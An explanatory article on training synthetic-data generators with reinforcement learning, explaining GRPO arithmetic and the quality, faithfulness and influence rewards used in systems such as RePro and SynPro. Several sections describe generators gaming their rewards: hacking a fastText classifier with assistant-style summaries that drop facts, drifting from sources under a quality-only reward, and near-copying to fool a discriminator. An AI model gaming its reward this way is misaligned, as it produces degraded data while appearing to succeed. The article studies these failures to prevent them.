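# Training synthetic-data generators with reinforcement learning: quality, faithfulness and influence rewards, and their over-optimisation

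## How a data generator is trained by reinforcement learning

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes to train another. The writing model usually starts from a human-written page, often scraped from the web, and rewrites it more clearly or turns it into another form, such as questions and answers. Developers can steer the writing model with instructions alone or train it for the job. Since about 2025, some researchers have trained it with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

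The set-up has four components. The *source* is the human-written document, and the *generator* is the model that rewrites it. *Scorers* are the classifiers, judge models and formulas used to compute a reward for each rewrite. The *student* is the model later trained on the rewrites. The purpose of the rewrites is to improve the student, but many set-ups don't use the student while training the generator, and this causes most of the difficulties in the field.

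Synthetic text is in demand because the supply of human writing is not growing as fast as the amount used for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Meta's Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will exhaust the stock of internet text between 2026 and 2032, and adds that quality filters often discard up to 99% of what web crawlers collect. Repeating the text that remains typically helps for only about four passes. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, which presents a system called SynPro, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small student model repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens until it stopped improving. By then it had processed 10.9 billion tokens,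 nearly fourteen passes, and performed about as well as it would have after one pass over 6.6 billion fresh tokens.

### One page through the pipeline

The same two researchers built an earlier system, *RePro*, which recycles web pages that filters would discard (Yu and Xiong, 2026). They show what it does to a page from a job-interview website. On the page, someone asks for the result of shifting the hexadecimal number 0xFF two bits to the right. An anonymous user begins a reply with "i THINK", writes out some binary digits and gets 0x3F, which is correct. The page also contains an invitation to add comments and a sign-in link.

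A small classifier that ranks web text as training material puts the page at the 4.8th percentile. The pipeline keeps roughly the top tenth, so the page would normally go to waste. The generator's rewrite labels the question and the answer, spells out the shift from 1111 1111 to 0011 1111, and drops the sign-in link. It also drops the "i THINK". The same classifier ranks the rewrite at the 97.9th percentile. (Nguyen and colleagues describe this classifier's training data: its good examples were synthetic instruction data and popular Reddit explanations. Part of the leap may therefore reflect a tidier tutorial style and not better content.)

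That is one page. The full order of events in RePro runs like this:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on about 41,000 source pages, with the scorers supplying the rewards.
2. The finished generator rewrites a pool of 72 billion tokens of web text.
3. The classifier picks the best 7.2 billion tokens of rewrites and the best 7.2 billion tokens of untouched human text.
4. A new student trains from scratch on the two halves together.

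The classifier in step 3 is a filter and gives no reward in step 1. SynPro instead runs in a loop. The student trains until it stops improving, the generator goes through another round of reinforcement learning aimed at that student, and the generator's new rewrites are added to the training set.

Rewriting can add claims that are not in the source, a risk that the interview page does not illustrate. Another of RePro's sources, a list of five facts about Gallipoli, says that the Allies withdrew. The trained generator's version says they withdrew "Despite initial advances", which the source does not mention. Because such additions can be small and sound plausible, a pipeline that rewrites billions of tokens needs some automatic check on faithfulness.

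### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to get a generator is to prompt a model that is already trained. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with Mistral-7B, without changing its weights. In their method, WRAP, the model rewrites web text in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like, terse and abstruse, or question and answer. They limited each passage to 300 tokens, because rewriting longer ones often lost information, and mixed real and synthetic text one to one. This made pretraining on their noisy web corpus about three times faster.

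ReWire, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, prompts a model ten times larger, Llama-3.3-70B, to reason about the purpose of a page before writing an improved version. Adding the best rewrites to the best human text raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points for students of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But the 1-billion-parameter student scored lower when trained on rewrites alone (0.270) than on human text alone (0.289).

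Prompting gives a developer little control over the generator. If the generator keeps turning lists into prose, the developer can only reword the prompt, which may not work. Fine-tuning gives more control. A larger model writes thousands of example rewrites, and the generator learns to imitate them. But the generator also learns the larger model's habits, which nobody has selected for their effect on a student model. Reinforcement learning needs no example rewrites. The generator writes several rewrites of its own, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

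RePro compares the three methods using the same 4-billion-parameter starting model (Qwen3-4B) and the same 400-million-parameter student. The score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result.

| How the generator was obtained | Student's score |
|---|---|
| No generator, human text only | 0.189 |
| Prompting | 0.198 |
| Prompting, with the rewards described in the prompt | 0.199 |
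| Fine-tuning on 50,000 rewrites by GPT-4o | 0.192 |
| Fine-tuning, with the rewards described in the prompt | 0.203 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.217 |

Describing the rewards in the prompt is the fairest test of whether reinforcement learning is necessary, because it gives the prompted model the same goals, but doing so gained almost nothing. The gap between prompting and reinforcement learning is also far larger than the noise that Yu and Xiong measured by redrawing the human text three times (a standard deviation of 0.00025). However, they did not have the resources to repeat the whole pipeline, and they were testing their own method. The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the reward. When they removed the faithfulness rewards and kept only the quality score, the student scored 0.195, slightly worse than with plain prompting.

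RePro also needs far less compute than ReWire, and nearly all of the saving comes from using a smaller model. Rewriting 72 billion tokens takes ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model 63,360 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. RePro's smallest generator, with 1 billion parameters, takes 727, including 29 for reinforcement learning. A prompted model of the same size would need just as little compute to run, so the case for reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the rewrites. *WRAP++* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that prompted generators of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters already compete with much larger ones.

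*Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sounds similar, but it uses reinforcement learning to train only the student. It prompts GPT-4o to write the practice problems and does not train it.

A limited search of papers from October 2025 onward found no laboratory that reports using a generator trained by reinforcement learning to make data for its production models. The largest student model in the RePro and SynPro experiments has 2.8 billion parameters.

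### GRPO, step by step

Both systems train their generators with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a model mathematics. A reward of 4 may be excellent for a very difficult page but poor for an easy one, so any such method has to compare each reward with the reward expected for that input. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead estimates it by averaging the rewards of several outputs sampled for the same input.

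For a generator, each round starts with one source and several rewrites of it, called rollouts. RePro and SynPro sample eight. The scorers give each rollout a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts and std is their standard deviation.

Suppose the generator produces four rollouts, each a rewrite of a source text that a quality scorer rates 3 out of 5. The ratings in this example are invented, but the reward weights are RePro's. Each rewrite's reward is three times the amount by which its rating exceeds the source's, plus one point for each of three yes-or-no faithfulness checks it passes.

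| Rewrite | Rating | Checks passed | Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cleaned up, nothing added | 5 | 3 | 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B: polished, but full of additions | 4 | 0 | 3 × 1 + 0 = 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C: almost a copy | 3 | 3 | 3 × 0 + 3 = 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D: a garbled summary | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0 + 1 = 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 16 / 4 = 4. The squared deviations are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. (Some software divides by one less than the number of rollouts, which would reduce A's advantage to 1.44. DeepSeekMath does not specify which divisor to use.) Training will make rewrites like A more probable and rewrites like the other three less probable. B and C get the same advantage because only the total reward counts, even though one invents material and the other does no useful work.

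The update itself adjusts the generator's weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens of all the rollouts:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability under the generator divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. Clipping limits how much the generator can gain from one batch of rollouts. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in RePro, raising the probability of a token in rewrite A increases the objective only until that probability has risen by 20%. At $\rho = 1.3$, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.67 = 2.17 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.67 = 2.00. The formula takes the smaller, which stays at 2.00 however much further the probability rises. For rewrite D, lowering a token's probability stops increasing the objective once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping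 matters only when the generator takes several steps on the same rollouts, because $\rho$ is exactly 1 on the first step.

RePro's printed formula divides by the probability under the original model, before any reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeekMath divides by the probability under the copy that sampled the rollouts. Taken literally, RePro's formula would remove any incentive to make a rewrite more than 20% likelier than it was under the original model. That hardly fits the large changes reported in the experiments, so the formula probably contains a notation error.

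The last term is the KL penalty, which penalises the generator for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed earlier version. DeepSeekMath estimates it for each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the earlier version divided by its current probability. The penalty is zero if the token's probability hasn't changed. If the probability has doubled, $q = 0.5$ and the penalty is 0.19, which RePro multiplies by $\beta = 0.005$. The result is about 0.001, tiny beside advantages of around 1. DeepSeekMath used a $\beta$ of 0.04, eight times as large. RePro and SynPro therefore have to rely mostly on the rewards to keep the generator sensible.

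Several consequences of this arithmetic matter for data generators in particular.

A reward term that is the same for every rollout in a group does not affect the advantages, because it cancels when the group's mean reward is subtracted. RePro subtracts the source's quality rating from the rewrite's. All the rollouts in a group share one source, so this subtraction leaves the advantages unchanged, although it may seem to reward improvement over the source. Without it, every reward in the example would be 9 points higher, and so would the mean.

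If all the rollouts for a source get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that source, as *RePO* (2025) notes. This happens easily with yes-or-no rewards once every rewrite passes.

Nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose four rewrites score 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. The standard deviation is 0.043, so the last rewrite gets an advantage of +1.73, more than A earned for being better by a wide margin. If the extra tenth of a point is noise in the scorer, the generator learns from that noise as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the wider field, describes this bias towards groups with little variation, along with a 2025 proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation. That change also weakens the signal from hard inputs on which only a few outputs succeed.

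Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. When a rewrite of the Gallipoli page scores above its group's average, the added phrase "Despite initial advances" becomes more probable along with the good sentences around it. Training can distinguish such additions from the good sentences only through repeated comparison with rewrites that lack them, and only if some scorer marks the additions down.

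### The true aim, and why scorers stand in for it

None of the rewards so far measures what the developer is after, which is a better student. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, write that aim as a formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big]$$

In the formula, the generator $\pi$ writes a whole dataset $D$, and a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ trains a student on it. A metric $\Phi$, such as accuracy on a set of tests, measures how good the student is. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this score over the datasets that the generator might write, and the best generator is the one with the highest average. The developer chooses $\Phi$, so even this "true" aim is only as good as the tests it relies on.

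A developer can in principle use $\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))$ directly as the reward, and early work did. In *Learning To Simulate* (2018), a policy picks the settings of a simulator, the simulator produces a training set, a model trains on it, and that model's accuracy on validation data becomes the policy's reward. Behl, Baydin and colleagues (2020), in *AutoSimulate*, objected that such methods need too much computation, since each iteration requires several complete rounds of data generation, training and validation. They replaced most of those rounds with an approximation whose slope they could compute. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, avoided reinforcement learning. Their generator made images, and they used calculus to trace the effect of every pixel through the learner's entire training, then adjusted the generator directly. This worked on small image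 tasks. Text is harder because a sampled word is a discrete choice that cannot be changed slightly to improve the result, so text generators go back to reinforcement learning and the heavy computation it requires.

With a language model, the direct approach requires a full training run for each reward. SynPro's figures give a rough estimate of the compute this would take. Its 400-million-parameter student took 162 H100 hours to pretrain. If every rollout were a whole dataset used to train its own student, a single update from a group of eight rollouts would take 1,296 H100 hours, and SynPro's 600 steps of generator training would take nearly 780,000. The actual generator training took 26 hours over all three rounds of the loop. Thrush and colleagues estimate that the direct approach could add thousands of times the compute of ordinary reinforcement learning for language models. Shorter student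 runs would take less compute, but the reward would then measure a less fully trained student.

Testing a model trained on the generated dataset is expensive, and it gives only one score for a huge number of texts. That score can't show which texts helped, or reveal an invented clause in one rewrite. Test performance has been used as a reward where the data is small. Thrush and colleagues describe SEAL, a 2025 system by Zweiger and colleagues in which a model proposes edits to its own training and the edited model's test performance is the reward. Thrush and colleagues judge the same approach intractable for their own data-generation tasks.

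Developers therefore reward single texts using *proxy rewards*, which are scores that they can compute in moments and that they hope will track the real aim, the student's performance. A quality score rates how good a text looks as training material, and a faithfulness score compares it with its source. Data influence comes closest to the real aim because it estimates how training on one text would change a student's loss (its prediction error) on a fixed set of examples. Thrush and colleagues derive a per-text reward of this type from the formula above.

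A proxy reward omits some of what the designers want, and the omissions depend on the task. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generator that writes annotated examples for a system that finds arguments in text. Its main reward comes from a discriminator, a model that tries to tell synthetic samples from real ones. In preliminary experiments the generator sometimes made only shallow changes to its source or reused the original wording, which could earn reward because a near-copy of a real sample looks real. The generator was therefore also penalised for similarity to the source. RePro instead rewards similarity, because its generator drifted too far from the source when quality was the only goal. In both cases the generator could raise its reward without producing the data its designers wanted. Over-optimisation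 occurs when training continues past the point where raising the proxy reward still improves the student.

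## Quality scores as a reward

A quality score is the easiest of these proxies to compute because it requires only the text. But "quality" can mean that a text is well written (grammatical, coherent and free of web clutter), informative (many facts for its length) or useful for training (a student model does better on tests after learning from it). The developer wants usefulness, which a score computed from the text alone can only estimate.

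In practice, these properties don't always occur together. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang et al., 2025) used many different methods to select 30 billion tokens from a 447-billion-token corpus, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on each selection.

| Selection rule | Student's average on ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Best writing style | 43.4 |
| Most facts and trivia | 45.8 |
| Highest educational value | 46.7 |
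| DataMan overall score of 1 | 38.4 |
| DataMan overall score of 5 | 49.1 |

The ratings for style, facts and educational value come from QuRating, an earlier set of scorers. Training on the text rated highest for writing style produced a worse student model than training on random text. A looser selection on style scored 45.0, so the loss probably comes from taking only the very highest-rated text, but even the looser selection gained almost nothing over random text. Text full of facts raised reading comprehension from 50.9 to 54.3 but lowered commonsense reasoning from 55.0 to 51.7. DataMan's lead is large, though part of it may come from the selection procedure, which also took account of subject areas.

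### Two scorers

DataMan, the scorer in the last two rows, supplies the quality reward in both RePro and SynPro. To build it, Peng and colleagues collected documents that a language model predicted unusually well or unusually badly, and asked GPT-4 to explain why. They condensed the explanations into 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, creativity, semantic density and topic focus, and added an overall score. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, at a cost of $13,858, and the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ratings. RePro and SynPro use only the overall score as a reward.

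The small model gives the same overall score as GPT-4 on 81.3% of test documents. To check GPT-4 itself, Peng and colleagues compared it with five human raters on just 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad, and found over 95% agreement. GPT-4 can evidently tell a good page from a bad one, but GRPO needs ratings that can separate eight rewrites of the same page by the same generator, and this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4's can. DataMan also receives only the text it rates. One of its criteria is accuracy, but without the source a small model can judge only whether a claim sounds right.

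Generators raise this score easily. In RePro, 20% of source pages scored 5. Prompting raised the share to 25%, and reinforcement learning to 60%. In SynPro, the average rose from 3.28 for source text to 4.26 for rephrased text and 4.19 for reformatted text.

The other scorer is the small classifier that ranked the job-interview page and its rewrite. It comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing pretraining datasets, and uses fastText, a fast and simple text-classification method. In effect, it learns a weight for every word and every pair of neighbouring words. To score a document, it averages the weights of the words and pairs in it and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs to the "good" class.

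The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were the instruction data and Reddit explanations mentioned earlier. The other half, the "bad" class, was a random sample of web pages, many of which are good. The score therefore measures how much more a text resembles instructions and answers than ordinary web pages, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it similarly.

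An example with invented weights shows how such a score can go wrong. Suppose a passage contains ten word pairs. Two of them, such as "Furthermore, the", have a weight of 3 each. The other eight, which include some casualty figures, have a weight of 0. The average is 0.6, which converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6}) = 0.65$. If a rewrite drops four of the zero-weight pairs, the average rises to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, even though the passage has lost information.

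The fastText classifier still works well as a filter. With students of about 1 billion parameters, *DataComp-LM* reports an average score of 30.2 with fastText and 27.5 with no such filter. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. The results depended heavily on the classifier's examples of good text. With 7-billion-parameter students, using Wikipedia instead of instruction data and Reddit posts lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7. FastText also needs little compute, whereas *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model takes about 6,000 H100 hours to process 15 trillion tokens.

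Its mistakes are strange, though. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival filter, trained a classifier by the same recipe. Many texts that it gave a 0% probability of being good were well-formed and resembled news articles. One listed donations by cosmetics and fashion companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many texts at 100% were noise or nonsense, including the highest-ranked one. The news-like texts may score low because news writing is common in the web sample and rare in the good class. The instruction data also contains a lot of code and mathematics, so noise full of symbols may resemble it.

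### Why the source's score drops out

RePro's quality reward is the rewrite's DataMan score minus the source's. SynPro uses the rewrite's score alone. Rewarding improvement is equivalent to rewarding absolute quality under GRPO, because the source's score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

If quality is the only reward, training compares a page's rewrites only with each other, not with the original page. Suppose a page scores 1 and its four rewrites score 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, so training makes the first three rewrites less likely even though each raises the score by three points. If the original page had scored 4, those three rewrites would have improved nothing, and their advantages would still be −0.58.

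The two systems do differ in the weight on quality, which is 3 in RePro and 1 in SynPro. If quality is the only reward, the weight has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The source's score still matters in one place, the choice of pages for RePro's reinforcement learning. Yu and Xiong excluded pages that already scored 5, because no rewrite could score higher.

### Rewarding quality alone

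To find out what the faithfulness rewards contribute, Yu and Xiong trained one RePro generator with DataMan as its only reward. On 128 validation pages, its DataMan score rose quickly and levelled off at a high value, while the measures of similarity to the source, structure and length all dropped significantly. In the earlier comparison, its student scored 0.195, against 0.198 with plain prompting and 0.217 with the full set of rewards.

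The gap between 0.195 and 0.198 is only weak evidence that the quality-only generator is worse than an untrained one. When Yu and Xiong changed only the prompted generator's sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are, the student's score ranged from 0.197 to 0.200. The safer conclusion is that a large rise in the DataMan score did not improve the student's score over prompting. The gap to the full reward, 0.022, is about seven times the range from the sampling settings.

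The experiment also does not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, where the student first improves and then gets worse as the reward keeps rising, because Yu and Xiong report a student only for the finished generator. An earlier version of the quality-only generator might have produced a better student, or the DataMan score alone may have been a poor reward from the start. The pipeline may have hidden some of the damage, because half of the student's data was human text and the fastText filter discarded the lowest-scoring rewrites.

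A quality score can still be useful as one reward among several. When Yu and Xiong removed it from SynPro, the student's accuracy fell from 0.503 to 0.479.

Yu and Xiong also tried fastText in place of DataMan as RePro's quality reward. The score rose almost at once to a high level and stayed there, and the rewrites took on an academic tone. They call this hacking the classifier. They don't report training a student model on these rewrites, so the evidence is a reward curve and the examples they inspected, one of which they print.

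### One page under three rewards

That example is the web page of five facts about Gallipoli. The facts take up about 50 words. All the versions below leave out the page's advertising label, comment widget and several lines of crawler metadata.

| Source | DataMan alone | fastText as the quality reward | Full RePro reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallipoli is a peninsula in Turkey | Kept, with a more exact location | "a geographical region" in Turkey | Kept, with a remark on its role in military history |
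| British and colonial forces attacked in 1915, during World War I | Kept, with a start date of 19 May and several war aims | Only "military operations" in World War I | Kept |
| It was known as the Dardanelles Campaign | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Deaths: 43,000 British, 15,000 French, 8,700 Australians, 2,700 New Zealanders, 1,370 Indians | All five figures kept | All five figures lost | All five figures kept, but as "casualties" |
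| The Allies withdrew | Kept, with a date and reasons for the failure | Kept | Kept, with "Despite initial advances" |
| The campaign is celebrated on ANZAC Day | Kept, with a date and the themes of the day | Kept | Kept |
| Bullet list | Four long paragraphs | One paragraph | Five short paragraphs under a bold title |

The quality-only version is more than five times as long as the five facts and reads like an encyclopedia entry. It gives the wrong start date, since the naval attack began on 19 February 1915 and the landings on 25 April. Many of its other additions are true, including the end of the withdrawal in January 1916, and the generator must have learned these in its own pretraining. A student would therefore learn some real history from this text along with the error. Because the error is written in the same confident style as the true facts, a scorer that rates style and plausibility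 has no basis for penalising it.

The version rewarded by fastText mostly describes the page instead of rewriting it. It begins "The text outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli" and ends by calling itself a concise summary. It mentions "a detailed account of the casualties" but gives no numbers, and it refers to losses "on both sides" although the source lists only Allied deaths. It reads like an AI assistant's response to a request for a summary. The classifier's good examples include a large set of assistant-style answers, which probably explains why such wording scores well.

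Yu and Xiong seem to have replaced only the quality reward in this run and kept the faithfulness rewards. If so, the faithfulness rewards didn't prevent the poor figures on this page.

RePro's own version is far better than either, but it still has faults. It changes the source's deaths to "casualties", which normally includes the wounded, so the tolls are vaguer. It also drops the bullet list, although one of the rewards is for preserving structure. Yu and Xiong say this version sticks strictly to the original content and structure, which is too generous. The untrained generator, with a plain prompt, did better on this page. It kept the list and all the figures and added nothing, though it also changed deaths to "casualties". A single page that the researchers picked can't show how often these faults occur.

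### A good filter can be a bad reward

Yu and Xiong also compared the two scorers as filters for human text. They selected 7.2 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the selection. Random selection scored 0.250, DataMan 0.256 and fastText 0.286. Adding DataMan's selection to fastText's lowered the score to 0.281.

DataMan barely beat chance here. Peng and colleagues reported a much stronger result, but they used a cleaner corpus and different tests, and they didn't compare DataMan with this classifier. Tied scores may partly explain the weak result. DataMan gives whole-number scores and a fifth of the pages get a 5, so if Yu and Xiong ranked pages by those scores, they could not have ranked the pages within the top tenth.

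In Yu and Xiong's comparison, fastText did badly as a reward, while DataMan combined with the faithfulness rewards produced the best generator. They conclude that a metric that is useful for selecting data may not be suitable as a reward. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on the fastText-rewarded text, so nobody knows how much the gaming would harm the student. Still, there are good reasons to expect a scorer to be more robust as a filter than as a reward.

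A filter that keeps the top tenth of a corpus can increase the share of any kind of text by at most ten times. If one page in a million is nonsense with a perfect score, then after filtering at most one page in 100,000 is, which will hardly affect a student model trained on the corpus. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring rewrites more common and the next batch of rollouts comes from the updated generator. Over a long run (RePro's training took 2,000 steps), a flaw that scores well can spread from a single rollout to nearly everything the generator writes.

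A less obvious reason follows from the source's score cancelling out. A filter compares different pages, and much of what makes one page more useful than another is its subject and content. A reward under GRPO compares rewrites of the *same* page, and a faithful rewrite can't change the subject or add content, so the rewrites differ mostly in style and detail. A scorer could therefore rank pages very well across the web and be nearly useless at ranking eight rewrites of one page. The selection results for DataMan and fastText don't test how well they rank rewrites of the same page. Measuring that would require training students on different rewrites of the same sources, chosen by score.

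Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, come close to isolating the effect of style. They had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three widely used classifiers of educational value, which are small neural networks trained on a large language model's ratings to give scores from 0 to 5. The average score rose with all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with the other two.

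FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested. At the usual cut-off of 3, about 5% to 7% of the documents moved from rejection to acceptance. A single fixed instruction produced these changes, without any optimisation against the classifiers, whereas a generator in training can produce many styles and keep whichever scores best.

Some of the bias comes from the language model whose ratings the classifiers learned from. Human annotators' educational scores for 100 documents averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The annotators were master's students, and the sample came from documents whose scores had changed the most, so the typical gap may be smaller. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any student models on the rewrites, so it is unclear whether the higher scores were a mistake. WRAP's results suggest that rewriting in a clearer style can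 help a student model even when the facts stay the same.

They also warn that people who want their text in training data could rewrite web pages to get past a filter. These people would then be optimising against the filter, in some of the same ways that a generator optimises against its reward. Filters are protected from this today mainly because most people who write web pages don't know about them.

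### Scores with many criteria

Yu and Xiong chose DataMan partly because it rates a text on many criteria. They cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, for the finding that rewards based on a rubric (a list of separate criteria) are more robust than a score on a single scale. This is plausible because a trick that raises one rating will often lower another. For example, the fastText version of the Gallipoli page ought to lose points for semantic density, since it contains almost no facts.

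RePro rewards a single overall score, so the 13 separate ratings matter only so far as that score reflects them. The ratings also tend to move together, which means they provide fewer than 13 independent checks. After training on the overall score alone, RePro's rewrites improved on all 13 criteria, although few reached a 5 for creativity or knowledge novelty.

The comparison with fastText can't settle the question either, because DataMan might resist gaming better simply by being a stronger model. DataMan is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, while fastText averages weights for words and word pairs. A fair test would use a judge of DataMan's size that gives a single rating with no rubric, but Yu and Xiong didn't include one.

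The quality-only run also shows a limit of quality scores that adding more criteria can't remove. All 13 criteria apply to the rewrite by itself, and the invented start date satisfies them because it is specific, relevant and consistent with the rest of the text. To catch it, a scorer needs either knowledge of the history or the source text to compare against.

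## Faithfulness to a source as a reward

A faithfulness reward compares each rewrite with its source. A rewrite is faithful if it says what its source says and adds nothing. Checking this is easier than checking whether the rewrite is true, because the scorer needs only the two texts, but a faithful rewrite can still be false. If a web page dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, a faithful rewrite keeps that date, and a generator that corrects it to 1066 makes the rewrite less faithful.

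In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge 93,322 sentences from answers to search queries for faithfulness (whether the supporting documents backed the sentence) and, separately, for correctness. In the paper's opening example, a document gives 1949 as the publication year of the novel *1984*, and an answer says that Orwell wrote it in 1949. He wrote it in 1948, and Ma and colleagues blame the error on too much trust in the document. But the document doesn't say when Orwell wrote the book, so on a strict reading the answer is unfaithful as well as wrong.

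Rewarding truth directly would be better than rewarding faithfulness to a source if a scorer could tell true sentences from false ones. Ma and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to do this, but it was poor at finding incorrect sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34 out of 1. F1 combines the share of incorrect sentences the model found with the share of sentences it flagged that were incorrect.

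A rewrite can depart from its source by adding, omitting or contradicting information. Suppose the source reads, "The bridge opened in 1932. It did not carry trains until 1958."

| Change | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Addition | The bridge opened in 1932 after long delays. It did not carry trains until 1958. |
| Omission | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| Contradiction | The bridge opened in 1932. It did carry trains until 1958. |
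| None | Trains first crossed the bridge in 1958, 26 years after it opened. |

A rewrite can contradict its source by changing one word, and a faithful paraphrase can change most of them, so similar wording is a poor guide to faithfulness. A scorer has to check the rewrite's claims against the source to find additions, and check the source's points against the rewrite to find omissions. It also has to decide which omissions matter, because a web rewriter is supposed to drop menus and adverts.

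### How each check works

RePro applies three checks to each rewrite. The check on meaning is BERTScore, a measure from *BERTScore* (2019). A language model turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the token's context. For each token in the rewrite, the method finds the most similar token in the source, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average over the rewrite's tokens is the precision $P$, which additions lower. The same average over the source's tokens is the recall $R$, which omissions lower. The usual final score is

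$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A rewrite passes if it scores 0.65 or more. Yu and Xiong chose this threshold because about two-thirds of a prompted model's rewrites reached it. The threshold therefore reflects what an untrained generator typically does, rather than human judgements of when a text has changed its meaning.

RePro checks structure by prompting Qwen3-4B, and SynPro by prompting Qwen3-1.7B. The model outputs 1 if the rewrite keeps the source's formatting, such as paragraphs, lists and code blocks, and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore meaning. In one of its worked examples, the name in a record changes from "Alice" to "A.", and the correct answer is that the structure is preserved.

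The length check passes any rewrite up to 1.25 times as long as its source. It has no lower limit.

None of this suits a generator that turns a page into questions and answers, since the format and most of the wording have to change. For this task, Yu and Xiong fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B as a judge, using 10,000 labels from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Under the labelling prompt, a question-and-answer pair is faithful if the source covers or clearly implies the topic and the answer is correct, supported and free of contradictions. Because the answer must be both correct and supported, this definition mixes truth with faithfulness, and a pair that repeats an error in the source has no clear label.

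The judge is 95% accurate on validation data. The validation labels probably also came from Gemini, in which case the judge shares whatever errors Gemini makes. The labelling prompt doesn't mention omissions, so eight easy questions about one paragraph of a long page would pass. An answer can also be supported by the source without answering its question. For example, one of SynPro's trained generators answered "What is the Delphi method?" with only the fact that it came out of American military work in the 1950s and 1960s.

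### Thresholds, sums and products

All of these checks are pass or fail, so a rewrite that passes gets no extra reward for being more faithful. A rewrite with a BERTScore of 0.66 gets the same faithfulness reward as one with 0.95. Among rewrites that pass, the total reward therefore depends only on the quality score, which may be higher for a rewrite that strays further from the source.

GRPO strengthens this effect, because a check has no influence on training for a page when all of that page's rollouts pass it. If 90% of a generator's rewrites pass, and each passes or fails independently, all eight rollouts pass for 43% of pages. At a pass rate of 99%, this rises to 92%. RePro's rewrites still averaged a BERTScore of 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.65. This is expected, because a generator that averaged exactly 0.65 would fail about half the time.

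RePro adds its three checks together, while SynPro multiplies them, giving a rephrased text 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise. A DataMan point counts for 3 in RePro and 1 in SynPro, so passing every check instead of none is worth one DataMan point in both systems, leaving aside SynPro's influence reward.

The two rewards differ when a rewrite fails only some of the checks. In RePro, a rewrite that gains a DataMan point but fails two checks as a result still has a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. In SynPro, its net gain is zero, as it would be if it failed only one check. Relative to quality, the product therefore penalises a first failure three times as heavily, but it adds no penalty for further failures. It also gives a struggling generator less to learn from, because if all eight rollouts fail at least one check, they all get zero for faithfulness, even if one of them failed only on length.

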